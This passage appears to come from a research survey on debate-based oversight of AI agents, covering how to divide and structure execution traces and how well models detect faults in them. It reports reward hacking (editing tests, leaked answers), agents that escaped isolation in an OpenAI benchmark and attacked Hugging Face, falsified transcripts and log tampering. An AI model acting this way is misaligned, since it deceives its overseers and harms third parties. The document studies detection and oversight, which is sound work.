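The researchers also tested whether the recovered names help explain a failure. They removed the agents' names from the logs of failed runs and asked a small 2024 model which agent was responsible. It was right in at most 4% of cases without the signals and 22–24% with them, compared with 35–54% when it had the original names. The 4% is a weak baseline because a model given no names has almost no way to produce the right one. In a run with four agents, choosing at random from a list of their names would be right 25% of the time.

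The method works only if every agent's developer has installed it beforehand. Rewriting weakens the signal, and replacing a tenth of the passages with unmarked text lowered accuracy by almost 6 percentage points. The researchers didn't consider agents that forge or suppress the signal. They got the best results by scoring 64 tokens at a time. Many shell commands are shorter than that, so the method may work poorly on the short actions that a debate is often about.

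Even a perfect signal of authorship shows only who wrote a passage. If the text of a request to delete something survived, the signal could help settle whether a second agent made that request, but not whether the deletion took place.

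## How finely should a trace be divided, and what if it is very long?

Granularity, the size of the units into which a trace divides a run, limits what a critic can show by citing one event. The logging software usually sets it before the debate begins. *Annotrace*, a tool that Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026) built for labelling traces, reads six log formats. Four of them nest small steps inside larger ones, and one records only whole messages. The same run could therefore be divided quite differently for the debaters, depending on the log format.

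### Choosing the unit

The web shop's run, with its 4,096 events and about 819,000 words, could be cut up in any of these ways:

| Unit | Number in the run | What the judge gets from one citation |
|---|---|---|
| Token | about 1.1 million | A fragment such as "UTC" |
| Event | 4,096 | The command that changed the time zone |
| Round (a tool call with its result) | about 2,000 | The command, and whether it worked |
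| Subtask | perhaps 20 | All the work on the test settings, about 41,000 words |
| Session | 1 | Everything |

If the units are too coarse, citing one doesn't reveal the fault inside it. In one run that Huang and colleagues show, a coordinating agent asked a helper whether Bill McCutcheon was an actor. The helper correctly said yes, and the run's final answer was also correct. But in its third search cycle, the helper had identified him in its reasoning as a software engineer. Someone labelling whole runs, or whole requests to the helper, would mark this as correct. The contradiction shows up only in a trace that separates the helper's cycles.

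If a trace is divided too finely, the evidence of a fault can be split across several units. An agent can move into the tests folder with one command and edit `settings.toml` with the next, and neither command on its own shows an edit to a test. Even a tool call should not be separated from its result, because the call alone proves only that the agent tried. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats each call and its result as one unit. It divides the agent's replies into paragraphs but keeps blocks of code whole.

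Each unit should be small enough for the judge to read in a few minutes and check, and large enough to show on its own what the agent did, what it acted on, and whether the action worked. Rounds usually meet both requirements, while tokens are too small and subtasks are too big.

The exceptions are fairly easy to fix. If the harness records the current folder with every command, the edit to `settings.toml` makes sense without the command before it. If a command prints a 30,000-line file, the harness can number the lines, so that a debater can cite lines 400 to 420 of that event. A trace can also be divided at several levels, so that debaters can choose the smallest unit that passes the test. *Annotrace* doesn't require a label on a step that contains finer steps, so nobody labels the same thing twice. A debate needs a similar rule, or a critic who cites both a subtask and a command inside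 it may seem to have found two faults.

Some faults can't be found by looking at any single unit. Sun and colleagues had a coding agent compare two optimizers, which are methods for training a model. The agent ran the standard optimizer once, tried 167 configurations of the alternative, and recommended the alternative because it scored higher. Each run was fine on its own, but the comparison was unfair because only one optimizer was tuned. To show this, a critic has to cite the single run together with the record of the search.

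In another part of the same study, annotators had to support each of 100 findings about coding sessions with the smallest sufficient set of units, and one or two were always enough. But they had been told to narrow any finding that needed more, and to drop it if that failed, so the result doesn't show that most faults can be proved with so few. A critic may still find it useful to narrow an accusation in the same way, until two citations prove it.

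### Turning a flat log into a structure

A flat log lists events in order but doesn't show which ones belong together. The easiest improvement is to put the events into a consistent form. *TraceSIR*, by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), converts the messages between a model and its tools into a format called TraceFormat. Each row is one round, with columns for the agent's thought, its action, and what it observed afterwards. In the invoice example, one row would contain the edit to the failing test and the result "42 tests pass".

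Fixed rules do this conversion, so anyone who runs it on the same log gets the same table. That matters in a debate, where a debater who loses might otherwise blame the formatting. *Annotrace* converts its six formats by fixed rules too. On 40 runs that researchers had earlier divided by hand, it reproduced all 235 of their units. (Its other reported result, that two models agreed on 91% of their labels, rests on 22 answers.)

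Linking events takes more work. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, connect steps by recording exactly what one step produced and what a later step took from it. In the shop's run, such links could connect event 2,730, which changed the settings file, to every later test run that read it. A critic could then quickly show which passing results depended on the new time zone.

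*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, by Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), uses links that also describe what went wrong. In one example, a group of agents had to count the physics papers available in the "ps" file format in an online archive. One agent wrote a script that looked for the letters "ps" in each paper's web address, which doesn't reveal the format. The script returned 0, which the group reported as its answer. The graph links the script to its result and the result to the final answer, and a note on each link describes what the later step inherited. A reader who doubts the answer can follow the links back to the script.

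Such notes are a problem in a debate because they can contain accusations, such as the one that the last step accepted the zero at face value. An accusation was reasonable in this study, where every run had failed and the only question was where. In a debate about whether anything went wrong, an index that both debaters share should contain only links that software can establish, such as that one command wrote a file and another read it. A critic who thinks the agent was careless can argue for that. Sun and colleagues take roughly this approach, building their graph by fixed rules and without a language model. The graph groups each user request with the agent's actions and replies, combines those groups into tasks, and links each task to the next one and to any earlier task that it explicitly cites.

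The top layer of a structured trace is a set of summaries that point back to raw events. Wang and colleagues use theirs to search from the top down. A model writes a goal and acceptance criteria for each subtask, checks whether the subtask met them, and examines individual agents and steps only in the subtasks that failed. This avoids a lot of reading when the aim is to explain a failed run. It works less well for finding broken rules, because a subtask can meet its goal by breaking one, as the shop's agent did when it made the test pass.

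### How much the structure helps

Bakish and colleagues used Who&When, a collection of failed multi-agent runs, to measure the effect of structure. In each run, annotators have marked the decisive step, the earliest one whose correction would have prevented the failure. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5 the same 125 runs in different forms and counted how often it named exactly the marked step.

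| What the model received | Exact step | Runs out of 125 |
|---|---|---|
| The raw log | 46.4% | 58 |
| The log, grouped into each agent's turns | 48.8% | 61 |
| A graph with summaries and links | 52.0% | 65 |
| An adaptive graph, all in one prompt | 50.4% | 63 |
| An adaptive graph, with the model choosing which raw steps to open | 55.2% | 69 |

To build the adaptive graph, one model decides separately for each run which steps to merge and which to link, and another checks the result against the log. The adaptive graph was no better than the simpler one until the reading model could navigate it and open the raw steps.

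The best version gains only 11 runs over the raw log, and each improvement along the way adds three or four. Elsewhere in the paper, Bakish and colleagues describe differences of up to four runs as sampling noise, so the total gain is more reliable than any single improvement. The versions ranked in the same order for two older models, though, and for these the simplest change made the most difference. Grouping the log into turns raised Claude Sonnet 4 from 21% to 48% and DeepSeek V3.2 from 20% to 45%. Neither became better at naming the agent responsible, so the raw log apparently made it hard for them to identify which of that agent's turns was wrong. Some of this may have been simply losing count of the steps.

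Structuring a trace doesn't always help. When Bakish and colleagues ran the fixed hierarchy of Wang and colleagues with Claude Opus 5, it found 45.2% of the steps, slightly fewer than the same model found in the raw log. Bakish and colleagues were testing a competing method, but they used its original code. On the other part of Who&When, which uses hand-designed agent systems, the adaptive graph reached only 29.3%, the same as the best earlier methods.

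These runs were also short. The average adaptive graph has between nine and ten nodes, and the largest node in a graph usually covers about three steps. The experiment doesn't show whether such graphs still help with a run of 4,096 events, where the model that builds the graph must first navigate the log on its own.

### When the trace doesn't fit in one reading

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. If a run leaves a trace of 5 million tokens and the critic's window holds 200,000, the critic can read the trace in 25 parts and find any fault that lies within a single part.

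But the user might withdraw a permission in window 3 and the agent might still rely on it in window 19, and neither window would look wrong by itself. With 25 windows, a fault that shows only when two are compared could be in any of 300 pairs, and one that requires comparing three could be in any of 2,300 combinations.

Checking all the pairs takes even more reading than this suggests, because two full windows don't fit into one. The critic would have to cut the trace into 50 pieces of 100,000 tokens and read every pair of pieces together. That takes 1,225 readings and 245 million tokens, 49 times the length of the trace. A window of a million tokens would reduce the problem to 5 windows and 10 pairs.

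The critic can use less computation by taking notes. If it writes up to 4,000 tokens of notes on each window, the notes total at most 100,000 tokens and fit in half a window. The critic reads the trace once, compares the notes, and returns to the original events wherever two notes seem to conflict. This should work for the withdrawn permission, which looks important as soon as it appears. It works less well when the importance of a passage only becomes clear later. For example, the critic may see no reason to note that the agent ran the standard optimizer once until it reads that the agent tried 167 configurations of the other one. Repeated halving, as with the two servers, doesn't help here because the critic has no second run to compare.

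In a debate, the critic does most of this searching. The judge reads only the two passages the critic cites and their neighbouring events, without having to compare windows. This still takes about nine minutes, as in the shop's run, although a person would now need about 260 hours to read the whole trace.

The proposer may have to search too. If the critic claims that nobody permitted an action, the proposer has to find the one message that gave permission, and if it misses that message, a compliant agent loses. So even a good judge can reach the wrong verdict if a debater has too little computing power to search the trace properly.

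This also affects how far a clean verdict can be trusted. A critic's failure to find a fault is weak evidence if the critic read only a third of the trace. The harness could log which events each debater opened and which pairs of passages it compared, and show the judge that log along with the arguments. If 25 critics each read one window, the search would look thorough in the log, but none of them could notice the withdrawn permission unless somebody compared their notes. All of this assumes that the fault was split between two places by accident. The search is harder if an agent or a debater scatters the evidence on purpose.

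### Long inputs that do fit

A model with a bigger context window can still miss what is in it. Sun and colleagues collected 100 real sessions in which people worked with a coding agent on Python software and later objected to one of the agent's decisions. The model under test is given the session up to just before the objection. It has to name the decision the user should have checked and cite one or two units as evidence.

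The researchers prepared two views of each session. The short view, "Local", starts with the user's latest request, and the long view, "Long", starts with the first request of the session. Each event has the same identifier in both, so a citation made from the short view also works in the long one. In a debate, the judge could also start with the short view and follow any citation into the long one.

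Three models read the full, unstructured history of each session. The average share of their answers that cited at least one correct unit fell from 67% in the shortest third of the sessions (median length about 9,500 tokens) to 42% in the longest third (about 86,000 tokens). Even the longest session, at 327,000 tokens, fitted into a single input. Longer sessions may be harder for reasons other than length. With the researchers' graph, the three models reached 53% on the longest third. The models ran with their reasoning off or set low, so the absolute scores probably understate what they can do.

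The test is also easier than the problem of the 300 pairs, because the annotators had to take their evidence from the short view, so the evidence always comes after the latest request. If models lose track of evidence even there, they will presumably do worse when half of it lies 3 million tokens earlier.

When the three models failed with the graph, the events that proved the point were always in their input, which covered the whole session. The models didn't recognise which decision mattered, so better indexing may not help. In a separate test that included sessions with nothing to report, GPT-5.6 Luna with the graph flagged 94% of the sessions that deserved it and 84% of those that didn't. GLM-5.3 flagged 54% and 16%. As a critic, Luna would waste much of the judge's time on false alarms, while GLM-5.3 would miss almost half of the sessions it should flag.

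### What summaries lose

*TRACE: Trajectory Risk-Aware Compression for Long-Horizon Agent Safety*, by Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), shares its acronym with Chang and Chang's proposal but is a different system. It starts from three reasons that signs of danger can be easy to miss in a long run. They may be sparse, with a few telling steps among many harmless ones. They may be delayed, so that an early step's importance becomes clear only after a much later one. Or they may be compositional, with individually harmless steps adding up to something harmful.

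TRACE uses two copies of a language model. The Compressor reads the whole trajectory, followed by 16 extra tokens trained to collect signs of risk. Its internal states at those 16 positions form a compact record. The Reader receives this record and the raw trajectory, and estimates the probability that the run was unsafe. Hong and colleagues included the raw trajectory because they reasoned that compression always loses detail, so a judgment based only on the record could miss a decisive local fact.

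The study compares TRACE with MAGE, a system that keeps a written memory and updates it during the run. MAGE has to select what to keep before the later steps are available, so it may overwrite an early clue. On LongSafety, a safety benchmark, MAGE's score fell from 78% to 55% as the inputs got longer, while TRACE's fell from 79% to 76%. All the models in the study had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, and TRACE needs training on labelled examples.

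A judge couldn't use the record, because they can't read 16 lists of numbers, and no debater could cite it. It could help a critic decide where to look, but it doesn't save the critic any reading, because both copies of the model still go through the full trajectory.

People can read written summaries, but these have the same weakness. *TraceSIR* separately shortens each thought, action or observation that exceeds a set length. A line in the middle of a long output may matter only because of an instruction 2,000 events earlier, and a model that shortens the output in isolation can't take that instruction into account. It also attaches the structured traces of the cases that a report mentions, so that readers can check the report's claims, but if those traces have already been shortened, the line may be missing there too. Six experts rated the reports 9.7% higher on average than those of Claude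 Code, a coding agent used for comparison, but a well-argued report can still rest on a summary that left something out.

An accurate summary can completely hide a fault. Suppose the top layer of the shop's trace contains the entry "Events 2,701 to 2,760: the agent adjusted the configuration and reran the tests, which passed." All of this is true, but a judge who reads only summaries would miss the fault and clear the agent.

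A debater must therefore be able to appeal from any summary to the raw events beneath it. Each entry should list the events it covers, and where the two conflict, the events should prevail. The judge shouldn't penalize the critic if a fault is missing from the summary, since that omission may be the critic's complaint. A negative statement in a summary, such as "the agent edited no tests", should count as one of the proposer's claims, whoever wrote it. Models seem to consult raw events when they can. When Bakish and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4 navigate a graph, it answered without opening any raw steps in only 1.6% of runs.

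### A record too large for its reviewers

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on a cybersecurity benchmark. The agents should have been isolated from one another, but they found a way to exchange messages and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the records at OpenAI's offices over six days.

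About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The reviewers also had around 1,300 extremely long transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. If all three had spent those six days reading messages for ten hours a day, they would have had nine seconds for each message and no time for the transcripts. So they handed most of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", and used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI.

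For some questions they used random samples. Of 30 agents picked at random, 9 had received assignments that went back to one coordinating agent. With a sample of that size, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%, which is enough to show that the coordinator mattered. A sample that small would almost certainly miss a single decisive message among 70,000.

The messages also fail the second half of the test for a good unit. Most would be short enough to check, but they are full of names and abbreviations that make sense only to someone who has read many other messages. The reviewers first took "PHASEONE" for a stage of a project, and learned on their third visit to OpenAI that it was the name of an agent.

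The data is missing a small part of the communication, partly because the agents also used other message boards, and the message times are reconstructions. The model that sorted the messages by topic was poor at distinguishing attempts to fool the benchmark's scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, so the reviewers merged the two categories in one of their charts. The reviewers don't know why so many agents stopped early on July 12.

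Even the raw record was not always reliable. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had falsified some passages, for instance by running a different command from the one shown. The reviewers saw only small-scale falsification.

A debate could have helped with the unreliable analysts. A second model could have challenged each of their findings by citing specific messages, and the three reviewers could have read only the disputed messages. Nobody has reported trying this on a record of that size, and it wouldn't have recovered the missing messages.

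## How well do models find faults in agent traces?

A critic that misses the fault leaves the judge with nothing to check, and one that reports nonexistent faults adds to the judge's work. Researchers have measured both kinds of error in models that read traces without an opponent. A critic trying to win a debate may search harder or report faults more readily, so these results are only a rough guide to how it would perform.

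### Finding the step in a run that failed

Failure attribution means working out which agent and which step made a run fail. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a collection for studying this, with 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Software generated 126 of the systems, and their runs have at most 10 steps. The other system was designed by hand, and its 58 logs have up to 130 steps. Three experts spent 84 hours marking the step that made each run fail, about 27 minutes per log, and were unsure of 15–30% of their first answers.

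Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, search the logs in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time and stopping at the first mistake, or repeatedly choosing the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake. Reading the whole log was the best way to identify the responsible agent, which it did in 53.5% of cases. But it found the decisive step in only about 9% of cases, fewer than the 12% expected from random choice. Reading step by step was the best way to find the decisive step, and did so in 14.2% of cases.

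The halving method found about 14% of the decisive steps. Unlike the client with two servers, GPT-4o had no second run to compare, so it had to guess which half was wrong, and after one bad guess it searched the wrong part of the log. On the longest logs, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps.

Luo, Ling and Fang (late 2026), in *CoLFA*, reran ten earlier methods with newer models and added their own. On Who&When, they always supplied the correct answer to the agents' task and counted every log equally. Their scores aren't directly comparable with the 14.2%, which averages tests with and without the answer and gives the two halves of the collection equal weight. The step-by-step method of 2025 would have scored about 20% under their scoring. With GLM-5.3-Flash, a current model, it scored 30%. Their own method, which works back from the final result through handoffs between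 agents and repeated content, scored 47% with the same model and 46% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Changing the method therefore helped more than changing the model, which fits the earlier finding that a restructured trace is easier to search.

Longer runs are still difficult. Luo and colleagues also used LongRCA, a set of 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps, and this time withheld the correct answers. The best method found the exact step in 23.6% of runs and came within five steps in 36%, so a judge who opened the cited event and its neighbours would usually not find the fault. On average, the method was off by 35 steps.

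A critic's task is easier than this in one way, because it can cite any event that proves the fault and doesn't have to find the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run. If an agent misreads a price at step 40 and charges it at step 60, the critic can cite the charge and the correct price. But a critic also has to decide whether there is a fault at all. These tests don't measure how often it would invent one, because every run in both collections had failed and the models were told so.

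### When some of the runs are clean

The support-desk test in *trajectory-judge* pairs each faulty run with the clean run that the researcher altered to make it. The pairs show why recall, the share of faulty runs flagged, can mislead. Where the fault left the reply to the customer unchanged, a model given only the request and the reply flagged 34–76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the matching clean runs exactly as often. It was reacting to the kind of request. For example, it flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds and none of 50 clean runs from three other kinds of request.

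Subtracting the flag rate on the matching clean runs from the flag rate on the faulty runs corrects for this. The difference was zero for the model that saw only replies. When the same model had to check each step, it flagged all of these faulty runs and no clean ones.

Those two conditions differed in both what the model saw and what it was told to do, so a follow-up varied each separately. When the model saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, it still flagged all 100 runs in which the agent refunded the wrong amount or skipped the eligibility check. But it flagged only 6 of 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy. A critic that sees the whole trace may therefore still miss faults unless it is told to check every step.

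Checking the steps isn't enough either. In another 50 runs, the agent followed the procedure correctly and then added an invented statement to its reply. The step-checking model flagged 9 of them. Eight of those 9 contained the same apology offering a voucher, and the model caught only one of the 42 runs with other inventions. In one of the runs it missed, the agent told the customer that it had cancelled a subscription, but no event in the trace records a cancellation. The model found all six steps correct and called the run clean with 92% confidence. A majority vote over three readings didn't help, because the readings mostly missed the same runs. A critic should therefore compare each claim in the final report with the trace as a separate task.

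A 14-billion-parameter model got the perfect score on the other faults, but on short scripted runs with a single fault each. An 8-billion-parameter model flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including clean ones. The larger model's false accusation rate could still be as high as 3.6%, because it was tested on only 100 clean runs. At that rate, if one run in 20 were faulty, nearly half of its flags would be wrong.

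The step-checking model also did worse when a real agent replaced the script. A rule-based checker found faults in 13 of 60 such runs, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. The model flagged 6 of the 13, although it had caught 44 of 50 scripted early stops. In the 7 it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then sent a reply that sounded like a solution. The model also flagged 4 of the 47 runs that the checker passed, and all 4 contained a repeated call.

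### Long runs on real applications

*AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on much longer runs, with a median of 121 steps. Annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one on a computer, for 166 hours in total. Swapping the instructions within a pair produces faulty runs, in which the annotator competently carried out a slightly different request. In one case the instruction was to make a logo with a triangle, but the finished logo has a pentagon.

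The fault in such a run is visible only when one compares the run with the instruction. When the researchers withheld the instructions from one model, it classified 98.9% of both the valid and the faulty runs as successful.

These are some of the results on the 528 hardest items. Some models could open screenshots and actions with tools, while others received the whole run in one prompt.

| Model | Faulty runs rejected | Valid runs rejected |
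|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with tools | 90% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with tools | 90% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with tools | 75% | 23% |
| GPT-5.5, one prompt | 81% | 44% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, one prompt | 62% | 6% |

GPT-5.5 with tools had the best overall accuracy, averaging 80.9% across the two kinds of run. It reached 92.6% on the 683 easier items. The hard items are the ones three other models often got wrong, so the rates in the table are probably worse than they would be on an ordinary sample. The faults are also all near misses and don't include crashes or endless loops, which might be easier to spot.

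The models had the most trouble identifying harmful side effects, where the person did what the instruction asked but also did something it didn't ask for. In one run, a status update also went to a Slack channel for the entire staff. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the run and GPT-5.5 rejected it. A model that looks for evidence of each requested item can find all of it here and never consider the extra message.

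The verifier in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) checks for side effects in a separate pass over the run. It uses GPT-5.2, and it writes its success criteria before it sees what the agent did, then picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues tested it on CUAVerifierBench, a set of 246 web runs by a small agent, 140 labelled by their own experts and 106 by outside annotators. It passed only 1% of the failed runs in the expert-labelled set and 8% in the outside-labelled set, but it rejected 32% and 31% of the successful ones.

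In both studies, the most accurate reader rejected about three in ten valid runs. Some of those rejections may be reasonable, because people also disagree about what counts as success. Rosset and colleagues measured agreement on whether a run succeeded using Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.53–0.57 between outside annotators, and 0.58 between the verifier and the annotators' combined labels. Lù and colleagues didn't measure agreement between independent annotators, but their reviewers excluded 327 of the 850 recordings meant as correct examples because they couldn't resolve their doubts about them.

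The outside annotators in the CUAVerifierBench study first judged each run on their own and then saw the verifier's verdict and reasons. They changed 16.6% of their judgments about success, nearly always from success to failure, after reading about a problem they had missed. This is encouraging for debate, since a critic would help a judge in much the same way. But nobody defended the agent, so we can't tell how many annotators would have changed back after a good reply.

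### Reward hacking

A run that cheats its scoring can be harder to recognise than one that breaks an instruction, because the result looks like success. In the BenchShield test described earlier, a model given only the transcript and the outcome did worse than guessing. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested the same ability on 517 coding trajectories, 249 of them honest. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the trajectories, with instructions to make the cheating emerge gradually and to avoid obvious cases. Three software engineers reviewed them, and their agreement on whether a trajectory contained a hack was fairly high (kappa 0.78).

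GPT-5.2, the best model, had a macro F1 score of 45% when it judged trajectories one at a time. Macro F1 averages the scores for the hacked and honest classes and reflects both missed hacks and false accusations, so it is not the share of hacks found. Random guessing would score about 50% on a set so evenly divided. When the model saw ten trajectories together, its score rose to 63%. All the models also did better when most of the trajectories in a group were honest. Showing a critic some ordinary runs for comparison may therefore help, though nobody has tested that in a debate.

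The models were fairly good at naming hacks that change the structure of code or tests, such as rewriting a test, but poor at naming hacks that depend on context, such as using leaked information or misusing a tool. Deshpande and colleagues read some of the models' reasoning and found three recurring mistakes. Models tended to dismiss low-quality solutions, such as ones with hard-coded values, as bad engineering rather than cheating. They also often cleared a trajectory because the user in it had accepted the work, or because the agent had disclosed its shortcut. A proposer could quote that acceptance or disclosure in a debate, so the judge needs to know beforehand that neither makes the work correct.

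False accusations seem to have been less of a problem here. Only 3.5% of the honest trajectories were unanimously accused, though that figure leaves out those with split verdicts.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, report much better detection on harder work. Their agents carried out research tasks, such as training a classifier or estimating a causal effect, and had explicit permission to cheat. A panel of three models, which saw only the submitted code and reported score, missed 33 of 505 confirmed hacks (6.5%) and flagged none of 102 honest submissions.

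The difference from the coding benchmark probably comes from how visible the cheating was. Most of the research agents used leaked test answers directly, which a reviewer can see in the code. The panel mostly missed hacks that resembled ordinary research choices, such as trying many random seeds and submitting the best-scoring one as if it were a constant set for reproducibility.

Reading the full trajectory exposed 21 of the 33 hacks that the panel had missed. Of the 12 that passed again, three may have been legitimate. The other nine depend on whether a statistical method was valid, so a critic who knew every action the agent took might still be unable to show that the result was unearned. The true miss rate could also be higher than 6.5%, because other language models helped decide which submissions counted as hacks, and a hack that fooled both them and the panel would not be counted.

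### Do stronger models read traces better?

Stronger models usually do better, but part of the change is in how strict they are. Rosset and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 in an older verifier, WebVoyager. On their in-house set, the share of failed runs that it passed fell from 45% to 10%, but the share of successful runs that it rejected rose from 24% to 44%. The improvement was clearer on the other set, where the share of failed runs that it passed fell from 60% to 28% and the share of successful runs that it rejected rose from 12% to 18%.

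A model's general ability doesn't reliably predict how well it finds faults in traces. Claude Opus 4.5 scored higher on coding benchmarks than the other models that Deshpande and colleagues tested, yet it missed most of the reward hacks when it saw one trajectory at a time, though it never flagged an honest one. In the tests by Lù and colleagues, a Qwen model with only 9 billion parameters averaged 70.3% accuracy, compared with 68.6% for GPT-5.5, when each had the whole run in one prompt. (The researchers merged screenshots for the Qwen model and not for GPT-5.5, so the comparison isn't quite equal.) With tools, GPT-5.5 gained 12 points, while the larger Qwen 3.6 27B lost 7.

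The newest models in these two studies and in the CUAVerifierBench tests came out in April 2026 or earlier, so current ones may well do better. Anyone choosing a critic should still test it on both traces with known faults and clean ones, since a model that flags everything would have perfect recall but would also flag the clean traces.

### The price of high recall

A critic needs high recall, because a judge who reads eight events out of 4,096 can't make up for a fault the critic never raised. False accusations are less damaging as long as the judge can recognise them, though they still take up time.

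Suppose again that 20 of 1,000 runs are faulty. One critic has the error rates of GPT-5.5 with tools, and another has those of Qwen 3.6 27B with one prompt. Each accusation leads to a debate that takes the judge nine minutes, as in the web shop example.

| Critic's error rates | Faulty runs found | Clean runs accused | Judge's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with tools | 18 | 276 | 44 hours |
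| Qwen 3.6 27B, one prompt | 12 | 61 | 11 hours |

The first critic finds six more faulty runs and takes 33 more hours of the judge's time. That extra time would be worthwhile if one of the six runs had deleted a customer database, but probably not if they had only misnamed some files. The rates come from deliberately difficult items, so there should be fewer false accusations in practice.

Faults are sometimes more common than this. When Huang and colleagues gave agents open-ended research tasks without permission to cheat, 30.5% of the runs contained reward hacking. If 300 of the 1,000 runs were faulty, the first critic would flag 270 of them and 197 clean ones, so most of the runs it flagged would be faulty.

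If the same model worked alone and its verdict were final, all 276 clean runs in the first example would fail. In a debate, the proposer can answer each accusation. If the judge wrongly upheld 5% of the accusations, the rate assumed earlier, about 14 clean runs would fail. For the debate to be useful, the critic also has to find faults that the judge would have missed alone.

The number of false accusations a judge could reject depends on what they are about. In one valid run from the tests by Lù and colleagues, the agent was instructed to put a copy of some code in a particular folder. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected the run, claiming that the copy was in a different folder. If the claim was false, the proposer could refute it by citing a screenshot that shows the folder. If the copy was in another folder but the annotators thought this didn't matter, no event in the trace would settle the dispute,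 and the judge would have to decide how strictly to read the instruction.

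## Does debate help a weaker judge?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether debate helps a judge assess an agent's run more accurately. In a September 2026 survey of agents, Syed and colleagues call the evidence for debate "primarily theoretical" and think it is too early to rank debate against other ways of supervising agents in real use.

The experiments that measure judges' accuracy are about stories, puzzles, programs and scientific facts. Whether their results apply to execution traces depends mainly on what the judge could check.

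### Hidden stories and visible answers

In the first tests, short debates failed to make judges more accurate about stories they couldn't fully access, according to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, judges who couldn't see the story did better with two debaters than with one consultant, and Khan and colleagues later found that debates between models also helped. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, then trained models to win such debates. Training the debaters made model judges more accurate, but training consultants to persuade did not.

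Kenton and colleagues added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem. Debate beat consultancy on these tasks, but it didn't consistently beat a judge who answered alone. Elasky and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the benefit in the story debates came from finding evidence rather than checking it better.

A long trace falls between these two situations. The judge may open any of the 4,096 events in the web shop's run but reads only eight, so the rest are effectively hidden until a debater cites one. A dispute about what happened, such as whether the agent edited a test, therefore resembles a dispute about a hidden story, except that the judge can also open the events around a quotation. Debate should help with these disputes, provided the critic finds the right event. A dispute about whether the agent's code is correct is more like the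 tasks of Kenton and colleagues, because the judge can open the code but may not understand it.

The story experiments also compared debate with a weak baseline, because their judges had almost nothing to go on without debaters. A trace judge without debaters could spend its nine minutes searching the log, and a model with search tools can do much better than guessing, as GPT-5.5 did on the long computer tasks. A fair trial would give the same judge the same reading time with and without debaters, and would probably show a smaller benefit than the story debates did.

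### When the critic knows more than the judge

The most detailed recent evidence on disputes about the quality of work comes from Elasky and colleagues. They used 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. A program can check the answers to both.

The stronger model writes a solution, and the same model, acting as critic, then reads it and says whether it agrees. In each of two rounds, the solver and the critic give speeches without seeing the other's speech from that round. The weaker judge sees the problem, the solution and the speeches, and decides whether the solution is correct. The baseline is open consultancy, which leaves out the critic.

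The score is again macro-F1, here for the classes of correct and incorrect solutions.

| Task | Debaters (solve alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Debate compared with consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
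| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

Debate clearly helped three pairs and made no measurable difference to the other two. The first gain depends partly on the wording of the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, consultancy did better and debate's advantage shrank to 7.3 points.

In the three successful pairs, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected correct ones about as often as before. A proposer's explanation tends to make a judge more likely to accept a solution, whether or not it is right. The critic gives the judge a specific reason to doubt it, such as an input on which the program fails or a square in the grid that breaks the proposed rule. On the code problems, giving the judge more explanation by adding a second consultant instead of a critic didn't close the gap.

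#### What separated the successes from the failures

Elasky and colleagues compared the critic and the judge on how well each classified solutions, with the judge seeing only the problem and the solution. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better, and the judge's score after the debate came within 3 points of the critic's. In the gpt-oss pair, the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and in the weaker Qwen pair it was only 0.7 points better, so the judge had almost nothing to gain.

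Debate can fail even when the debaters are better at checking solutions than producing them. Every debater in the study was better at checking, including those in the two pairs where debate failed.

The judge also has to check what the critic says. The researchers reviewed judges' responses to see whether they had worked through the problem themselves. Judges in the successful pairs did so in 91–100% of the debates they decided correctly. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67–82% of the consultancies it decided correctly, but in only 16–31% of the debates it decided correctly. It tended to summarize who had said what instead.

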